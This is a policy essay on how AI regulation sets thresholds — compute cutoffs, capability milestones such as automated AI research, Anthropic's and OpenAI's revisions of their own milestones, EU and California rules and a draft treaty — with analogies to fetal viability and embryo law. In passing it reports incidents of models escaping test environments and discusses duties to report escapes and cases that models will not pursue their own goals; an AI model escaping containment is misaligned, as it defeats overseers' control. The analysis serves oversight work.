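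State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his earlier and stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so it would have missed smaller models too.

California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. In a finding attached to the law, which AGORA reproduces, they wrote that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of that power and the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

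On 18 November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing both during training and after release, according to the announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. If the baseline applies to every company, the choice between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 will matter less, because developers below the threshold will still have some duties.

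### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably less. IT之家 reports that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

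This is the strongest evidence so far that the American threshold has become under-inclusive. It comes from a company that knows the true totals and, by McCandlish's account, weakened its competitive position by revealing them. The figure also appears to cover all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a later clarification that it includes reinforcement learning.

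McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that techniques found since then could produce an equally capable model with a third of that, which would be at the threshold. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov lowered his earlier ones after McCandlish's statement.

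If Nesov is right about the largest models, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law and has to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report with each release applies only to frontier models, so Anthropic could legally have released several of its 2026 models without one. A less careful company that had trained only models the size of those would have no duties under the law.

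The disclosure also matters for proposed treaties to limit AI, some of which rely on inspectors finding every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model takes a third or a tenth of the compute that negotiators assumed, a secret project needs correspondingly fewer chips, and there are many more places to hide it. Goodman and his colleagues would have recognised the problem of widely available computers becoming good enough for the work that a government wants to control.

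Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under 2,400, but there is no sign that Anthropic designed its models to stay under 10^26. McCandlish attributed the low totals to efficiency, and Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models.

### Should the number be 10^25?

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it regarded 10^26 as a starting point. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory federal regulation with a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish says the lower number may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The company cannot be sure of this because its competitors keep their totals secret.

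David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he put the threshold about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with roughly 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He also thinks compliance costs would favour well-funded laboratories over small ones.

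Sacks is right that compliance costs can favour large companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it, and a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. Anthropic could therefore have more of its models covered than anyone else and still gain an advantage over smaller rivals. Training costs also support his argument, since many start-ups can raise the roughly $10 million that Clark estimated for a training run of 10^25 operations.

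Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is much weaker after McCandlish revealed, four days later, that most new models at Anthropic, a leading developer, had used less than a tenth of that. A threshold set near 10^27 to spare start-ups would have spared most of Anthropic's models too. Sacks's phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is also hard to reconcile with the forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 worldwide by the end of 2028, many of which will come from the same companies. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models and will never train one of that size.

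The number of small firms covered depends mainly on whether the law also has a test for company size. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese account of Amodei's essay, describes leading companies that exceed 10^25 operations or have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. McCandlish describes the lower threshold as applying to large developers' models. If a company has to meet both the compute and size tests, a start-up with $40 million in revenue and modest research spending is not covered, however much compute it uses. If either test is enough, it is covered as soon as it trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and Sacks's objection is a serious one.

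A size test would protect small firms but would miss a dangerous model from one of them, the risk that California's legislators mentioned in their finding. This may be acceptable for now, because few small companies can match the leading developers. It becomes less acceptable each year that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

Even if Congress adopted 10^25, the number would soon be out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. Under the range that Ho and colleagues gave, a tenfold fall could take 17 to 47 months. The lower number would therefore offset roughly two years of ageing, and a federal bill can easily take that long to pass.

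In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that more efficient training would not make outdated in this way. Laboratories would set common limits based partly on a model's loss at the end of pre-training, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If a better algorithm reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model would still reach the limit.

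In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing loss figures for the company's own models. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A laboratory could keep a model's loss constant, spend another year on reinforcement learning, and end up with a far more capable model that was no closer to the limit.

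## How milestones age

A milestone ought to last longer than a fixed number because it is tied more closely to the dangerous ability being regulated. As training becomes more efficient, models need fewer operations to reach that ability, but the ability stays the same. In October 2024, Anthropic set a milestone for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect 21 months later, describes the ability in nearly the same words. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold aimed at the same models would have had to fall by about 84% over that period.

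Milestones can fail too. A technology can bypass one, as embryo models do when they never form a primitive streak. Other milestones move as the technology improves.

### Fetal viability

A fetus is viable when it could survive outside the womb, with medical help if necessary. From 1973 to 2022, the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion only after viability, and required exceptions where the woman's life or health was at risk. How early in pregnancy a fetus reaches this threshold depends partly on hospital equipment.

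In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the Court put viability at about 28 weeks of pregnancy, or sometimes as early as 24. By *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) it was 23 or 24 weeks. *Mortality, In-Hospital Morbidity, Care Practices, and 2-Year Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants in the US* (Bell, Hintz and colleagues, 2022) reports on babies born between 2013 and 2018. Among those who were actively treated, 30% of babies born at 22 weeks and 56% of those born at 23 survived to leave hospital. But only 11% of all babies born at 22 weeks survived, because doctors did not attempt treatment in most cases. The date of viability therefore depends on whether doctors are willing to attempt treatment as well as on what treatment can achieve.

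Justice Sandra Day O'Connor identified the design problem in 1983, when she wrote in her dissent in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health* that the *Roe* framework was "on a collision course with itself". Besides viability, *Roe* had a threshold at about the end of the third month, after which states could regulate abortion to protect the woman's health. As abortions later in pregnancy became safer, the medical reason for that threshold applied only from a later date, while better care for premature babies made viability earlier.

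Justice O'Connor's reasoning was sound, but *Roe*'s two thresholds never met. She thought viability in the first three months of pregnancy might be possible fairly soon. If viability had kept moving earlier as fast as it did between *Roe* and *Casey*, it would have reached about 16 weeks by 2022. Instead it slowed down near 22 weeks, because a fetus's lungs are too immature before then. *Casey* also abolished the three-month threshold, leaving viability as the only moving one.

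O'Connor was one of three justices who wrote the main opinion in *Casey*, which kept the viability threshold. They argued that once a fetus has a realistic chance of life outside the womb, the state can reasonably protect it as a separate life. On this view, better medicine changes when the reason applies but not the reason itself, so the date should move. This defence works if the threshold is meant to track the capacity for independent life, but not if it is meant to track something about the fetus itself, since two identical fetuses at 23 weeks could have a different legal status in 1973 and 2022.

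The Court made the second argument when it overturned both decisions in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The majority objected that viability depends on the state of medicine and the distance to a good hospital, and that doctors can only estimate a fetus's chances of survival. Chief Justice John Roberts, who would not have overturned *Roe* entirely, agreed that viability was the wrong line. Still, *Dobbs* is weak evidence that a moving milestone cannot last, because this one lasted 49 years and the case was mainly about whether the Constitution protected abortion at all.

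A backup numerical cutoff would have removed some of the uncertainty, but the Court had ruled one out in *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). It held that legislators could not make the number of weeks, or any other single factor, decisive, and that the attending doctor had to judge each case.

Britain instead adopted a fixed limit. An English law of 1929 protected a child "capable of being born alive" and treated 28 weeks of pregnancy as initial proof of that capacity. In 1990 Parliament set a limit of 24 weeks for most abortions, in the same Act that created the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. MPs rejected lower limits, including 22 weeks, in 2008. Some babies now survive at 22 or 23 weeks, so the limit no longer matches the earliest point of survival. But it is the same in every hospital and does not change when a hospital buys better ventilators.

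A capability milestone can move, as viability does, if it compares a model with whatever tools people have at the time. OpenAI avoids this by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the online resources of 2023, and assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to work but no initial expertise. Tying the baseline to a year keeps the milestone from moving but makes it harder to test. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was difficult in practice, and it will get harder as fewer volunteers remember how to do research without AI.

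### When the test wears out

Even if a milestone doesn't change, evaluators need a test that shows whether a model has reached it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When Epoch AI launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Strong models all score close to 100% on a saturated test, so evaluators can't use it to tell which is stronger.

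A test can also become inaccurate before anyone gets full marks. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. If a regulator had written "80% on SWE-bench Verified" into law, the threshold would still have been clear, but it would no longer have measured the intended ability.

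Most companies describe their milestones in words, so they can replace a test that is no longer useful without changing the milestone. But somebody has to build the new test, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has struggled to keep up. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR (2026), the tasks it originally used to calculate time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

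That became a problem early in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a working week. The range was wide because the model had nearly mastered METR's tasks, leaving few long ones to test it on. For some of those, METR had only estimated how long a person would take.

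More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. If METR timed five people on each of 50 one-hour tasks, that would take 250 hours of skilled work. With 27-hour tasks, it would take 6,750 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers could be checked. They estimated that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if METR built tasks four times as long as today's models can manage, models would catch up in about seven months.

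Time horizons are also a poor measure of research judgement, such as choosing which question to study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes METR's attempts to test this judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI could not yet replace whole research teams. But they depend on human graders' opinions, so a company would have more grounds to dispute them than a failed coding test.

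Tests for biological risk have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so those tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

### The milestone for automated research

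Companies can also rewrite a milestone as their models get close to it. Anthropic has revised its milestone for automated AI research several times since adding it in 2024:

| In force from | What would meet the milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or AI makes two years of progress in one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024 |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate milestones with different duties |
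| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as expected without AI's help and could accelerate further |
| July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, and further acceleration must seem likely |

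The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher milestone. Two weeks earlier, it had said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached that milestone. Part of the reason was that an easier test was no longer useful. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out both research milestones by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.5 already had a time horizon of about five hours.

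Removing the entry-level milestone reduced immediate protection only a little. The milestone required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the model would not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own, a risk on which Anthropic was already publishing reports. But the removal also eliminated an early warning between ordinary models and a doubling of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) suggested that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

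The duties attached to the higher milestone changed more. In 2025, a model that could dramatically accelerate progress required at least security against theft by foreign governments. Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended security of about that strength for the whole industry, and itself plans to carry out ambitious research on security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that doubling the pace of progress was different from doubling researchers' productivity. It also dropped the baseline of 2018 to 2024, so the company now had to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Its new example of a doubled pace was an 81-fold gain in a year, down from about 1,000-fold in the 2024 policy. The milestone itself fell by less than this, because the older figure also counted improvements made after training, which Anthropic had estimated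 at threefold a year. Including those improvements at the doubled pace would raise the new example from 81-fold to 729-fold.

The July revision made the milestone harder to reach in some circumstances. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut normal progress to a 4-fold gain a year, AI research tools raise it to 16-fold, and the fastest sustained pace before such tools was 9-fold. That 16-fold pace is fast enough under the April wording, which requires a 16-fold gain (4 × 4), but not under the July wording, which also requires an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

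Anthropic explained that the milestone was meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting models speed it up further. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. This is a good reason for the new wording, but the change would also let the company overlook how heavily its research had come to depend on AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the milestone "has proven difficult to operationalize".

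Some of its revisions made a milestone easier to reach, at least in part. Until May 2026, the milestone for new kinds of biological weapon required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. It now requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must also be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

### Reasons and suspicions

Anthropic's general explanation for the February rewrite was that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It also said that some protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible without help from governments or other companies. It could have redefined those protections to make them easy to achieve, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

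GovAI thought it was better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it would not fulfil. But it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

METR criticized how Anthropic applied the milestone. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

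Anthropic's milestone is hard to apply partly because the best estimate of the pace falls almost exactly on the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range is well short of the milestone, and the high end is well past it. METR also measured against a particular recent period, while Anthropic's policy requires two other comparisons. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help its competitors.

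In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the milestone, basing this on the models it expected to build.

That declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic revised the wording in July to avoid ever reaching the milestone. The declaration may still have come late. According to a briefing by the newsletter Ghosts in the Machine (2026), Anthropic said in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

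OpenAI has revised its research milestone too. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, gave the example of a Critical-level model that could, without human help, find and confirm a way to train models with half the compute. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. One doubling of efficiency would no longer be enough. OpenAI said the new framework had a sharper focus and gave clearer guidance. A sustained speed-up is easier to recognise than a single discovery, but it also gives a later warning, since several months at five times the 2024 pace could produce more than a year of progress before OpenAI confirmed the speed-up.

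### What better institutions could fix

Whether a milestone moves with the technology depends on how it is drafted. Fetal viability moved because the Supreme Court defined it by the medical care available at the time, while the primitive streak, which Parliament adopted as a milestone in 1990, still appears at about the same point in a normal embryo's development. A regulator who wants a capability milestone to stay fixed can name a baseline year, but the comparison will get harder to test over time.

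Capability milestones in general depend on tests that can become outdated, and the tests get longer and more expensive as models improve. A well-funded regulator could build them sooner and keep the questions out of training data, but it could not make a year-long laboratory trial finish before the next model came out.

How a milestone gets rewritten depends mostly on who has the power to rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No one outside the company's governance has to agree. The company publishes each version with a list of changes, which lets outsiders compare them. Governments can also rewrite thresholds, as the United States did with its limits on computer exports, but an increase from 20,000 to 28,000 is easy to see. When a company changes "could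 lead to" into "seems likely to lead to", readers have to work out whether it has clarified the milestone or moved it, and the company usually knows more than they do about how close its next model is to reaching it.

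## Combining and updating thresholds

Fixed numbers go out of date, and companies can rewrite their own milestones, so many laws and proposals combine the two kinds of threshold and give somebody the power to change them. A duty that applies when a model meets either threshold covers many more models than one that applies only when a model meets both.

### Backstops

A backstop is a fixed number, such as the 14-day limit in British embryo law, after which the law treats a milestone as reached, whatever the evidence shows. The duty begins when the milestone or the number is reached, whichever comes first.

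This design is useful when a milestone is hard to observe, and it may be the only option when nobody can safely test for the milestone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so inspectors cannot wait for a demonstration. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development above the compute limits "shall be assumed" to have superintelligence as its aim. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the limit, could not defend itself by showing that it only intended to build a better chatbot.

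A backstop works best when the number is close to the milestone. The 14-day limit is close to the usual date of the primitive streak, but nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. The treaty's limit of 10^24 is below the 3 × 10^24 operations used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in public use. If the milestone is far above the limit, the treaty bans many harmless models, but if better algorithms bring the milestone below the limit, the backstop gives no protection.

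### Number first, then tests

In a filter, the numerical cutoff determines which models must be tested, and the test results determine which of those need safeguards. California's SB 53 works this way. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must describe how they assess whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use the results to choose safeguards. The law does not require this assessment for models below 10^26 operations.

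An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, while a capability test catches 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| Design | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 90% | 30% |
| Test alone | 80% | 10% |
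| Filter (number, then test) | 72% | 3% |
| Backstop (number or test) | 98% | 37% |

The filter misses more dangerous models than either part would alone, because it misses a model whenever either part does. It makes sense when the duty is expensive and false alarms do real damage, while a backstop makes sense when missing a dangerous model would be much worse than burdening a harmless one. The two parts' errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unusually efficient small model might both stay under the numerical cutoff and surprise its testers.

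AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would strengthen both parts of the state's filter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says developers would have to assess models before internal use as well as before release, and the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large developers. If these changes raised the two detection rates in the example to 98% and 90%, the filter would catch 88% of dangerous models instead of 72%.

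### The European presumption, step by step

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, a model that exceeds the numerical cutoff is presumed to have reached the milestone, but its developer can argue otherwise. Suppose a company plans a general-purpose language model with 120 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. By the standard formula, training will take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25.

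1. The company approves the plan on 1 March and now knows that the model will pass the threshold. It must notify the European Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest, even if training has not begun.
2. With the notification, the company may send arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might explain that most of the compute will go on rare languages, and that smaller versions score far below the leading models in reasoning and coding.
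3. The Commission assesses the arguments. If it finds them poorly substantiated, it rejects them, and the company owes the full set of duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security.
4. If the Commission accepts them, the company still owes the basic duties on documentation and copyright.

The company could also avoid the presumption by cutting its training data by a quarter, which would bring the total to 9.7 × 10^24. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy and number of users. The annex contains a second presumption, that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company whose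 model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

This is fairer than a backstop to a company with an unusual model, and it gives the company a reason to produce evidence. But the company submits its arguments with the notification, when the model may not exist yet and the only evidence may be forecasts from smaller models. The procedure is also one-sided in practice, because a developer above the threshold has to come forward, while one below it can stay silent until the Commission notices.

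The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As more developers pass 10^25, more of their models will be well behind the most advanced ones, and more companies will have a good argument for an exception. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, so exceptions could become routine unless the Commission raises the threshold or rejects arguments that the Act's definition seems to support.

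### Thresholds that move with the leaders

Regulators can also avoid outdated numbers by comparing each model with the best ones available. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best ones. It recommends a basic level of outside auditing for all these systems and a more thorough level for the companies closest to the frontier.

This kind of threshold needs no revision, but it can move very quickly. METR estimates that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. If the best model today can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, a model a year behind can complete tasks of about 2.7 hours. If the trend continues, the best model a year from now will complete tasks of about 270 hours, and today's best model will be about to drop out of the frontier category.

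A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon today will still be able to do so after better models appear. A relative threshold is therefore a sensible way to direct scarce auditors to the newest and least understood models, but a poor way to decide when a developer can remove safeguards. A regulator could fix this by keeping every model covered once it has entered the category, though the list would grow each year.

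A relative threshold is also hard for companies to apply. A developer cannot be sure whether it is within a year of the leaders if its competitors keep their best models secret. It may learn that it has left or rejoined the category only when another developer announces a new model.

### Thresholds for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating developers instead of models, with a trigger such as $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. Rules about individual models can miss this conduct. A more efficient training method can also bring a model below a compute threshold without making its developer any smaller.

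A spending test also covers well-funded laboratories with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses. Under AB 1, the strongest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, regardless of their revenue.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that somebody has to define which spending counts. SB 27, a second California bill introduced on 7 December, would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $1.4 billion on research, including $600 million on smaller models, would have a countable total of $800 million and fall outside the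 bill. They also worry that a large developer could let start-ups do research with its models and later benefit from the results.

A company threshold will also miss a small firm that does something dangerous cheaply. This exemption is deliberate for duties that a small firm may be unable to afford, such as employing auditors or publishing long reports. It is harder to defend for a duty to report that a model has escaped, because reporting costs little and matters just as much whoever built the model. AB 1 reflects this difference by applying some of its requirements to all frontier developers, whatever they spend.

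### Who may change the number

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which can add to or amend details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives this as an example of how regulators could revise thresholds quickly.

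The Act requires the threshold to reflect the "state of the art", which could justify either lowering or raising it. Developers are getting the same abilities from less compute, so a regulator concerned with danger should lower the threshold. But cheaper chips are also leading many ordinary companies to train models above 10^25, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator wants to cover only the leaders. The Commission therefore has to choose between two readings of the law's purpose, a more political decision than updating a technical figure.

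California's legislators rejected a similar power when they dropped a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. There was a good argument for removing it, since the attorney general also enforces the law and would have decided both whom it covered and whom to sue.

In its place, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology lists what it has to consider. The definitions should let companies determine as early as possible whether the law covers them, make this simple to work out, and let outsiders verify the answer. The department must also consult the public and follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The main kinds of threshold do very differently on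 the three practical criteria:

| Threshold | Early? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Yes, from the training plan | Mostly, though later training also counts | Partly, from cloud companies' records |
| $500 million in revenue last year | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts |
| $100 million a year in frontier research | Usually, from the budget | Only with a clear definition of such research | Yes, if auditors examine the spending |
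| A dangerous capability | No, because the model must exist first | No | Only with access to the model |
| Within a year of the best models | No, because it depends on competitors | No | Only for models that outsiders can test |

The criteria thus favour numerical thresholds, regardless of which threshold best identifies the most dangerous models. But the department must also ensure the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more frontier models and meet the practical criteria almost as well. Legislators are considering this change in AB 1, before the department's first report is due.

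### Speed, control and predictability

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by 23% in three months, 41% in six and 65% in a year. A threshold could therefore lose a quarter to two-fifths of its value while the Commission waits for objections. It would lose about two-thirds under an annual review that leads straight to a new law, and nearly nine-tenths if legislators ignore the review for another year.

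Changing a threshold quickly can disrupt companies' plans, however. Suppose a developer plans a four-month training run of 6 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the second month, the company faces duties it had no chance to plan for. The regulator can avoid this by announcing changes several months ahead or by applying them only to new training runs, although both give companies time to start large runs under the old rule.

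A legislature could instead write the decline into the law, for example by halving the threshold every eight months unless the regulator stops it. Companies would then know the threshold years in advance. But nobody knows the right rate. After two years, thresholds based on the fast and slow ends of Ho and colleagues' range would differ about eightfold.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to update a compute threshold. When a new model matches an earlier one's results on a broad set of tests with less compute, the regulator would lower the threshold. If the earlier model took 10^25 operations and the new one 4 × 10^24, a threshold of 10^25 might fall to 4 × 10^24. A practical advantage over milestones is that companies and regulators would argue about test results only when the regulator revised the threshold, rather than every time someone trained a model. The method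 would still depend on tests that strong models have not saturated and on developers reporting how little compute they used.

Legislative control also matters more for some changes than others. A legislature could let an agency move a reporting threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 and keep changes outside that range for itself. The agency could then respond within months, and companies would know the lowest threshold it could set. California's current arrangement gives the legislature more control but doesn't guarantee any response. According to the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, the state's early choices, including which companies to cover, will shape how it manages risk for years.

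### Proposals to restrict development

Most AI thresholds in force trigger reports and plans. Several newer proposals would limit what companies can develop:

| Proposal | What it measures | What it would restrict | Who could change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (2025) | Operations used in training | Training above 10^24, and further training of existing models above 10^23 | An international technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
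| AB 1 (2026) | Operations per model and annual research spending | Internal use and release without a risk assessment; state officials could also issue emergency orders | The Legislature, which would set the numbers in the bill |
| SB 27 (2026) | Share of computing power used for research, and time since a model last changed | Research into more capable AI, and the use of new models to do it | California's Office of Emergency Services |

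Under the treaty, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need advance approval from inspectors from both the United States and China, who would also check that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could allow exceptions to the ban for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because such research would otherwise undermine a compute limit. It estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest group anyone could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years the same chips could reach the same ability with a ninth of the compute, in about 81 days. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limits, which would eventually cover ordinary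 consumers' computers. Restricting research slows this progress, but inspectors can verify what chips are doing more easily than what researchers are thinking about.

The treaty would let the head of its technical body change a compute limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it, so either government could end an urgent reduction by withholding its agreement.

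SB 27 would regulate how fast companies use AI to improve AI, rather than how large a model they can train. From 1 April 2027, the largest developers could use no more than a certain percentage of their computing power for frontier research. After last changing a model, they would also have to wait a certain period before using it for such research themselves, although they could sell access to it immediately. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank.

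A cap on the share of computing power used for research does not limit the total amount used. If the cap were 40%, a company using 60 of its 100 units for research could comply by cutting research to 40 units, or by keeping all 60 and buying 50 more units to serve customers, since 60 is 40% of 150. The waiting period is more like the fourteen-day limit, because an inspector could check it by comparing two dates. If the period were three months, a company that last changed a model on 1 May could use it for research from 1 August, and any further training would restart the waiting period.

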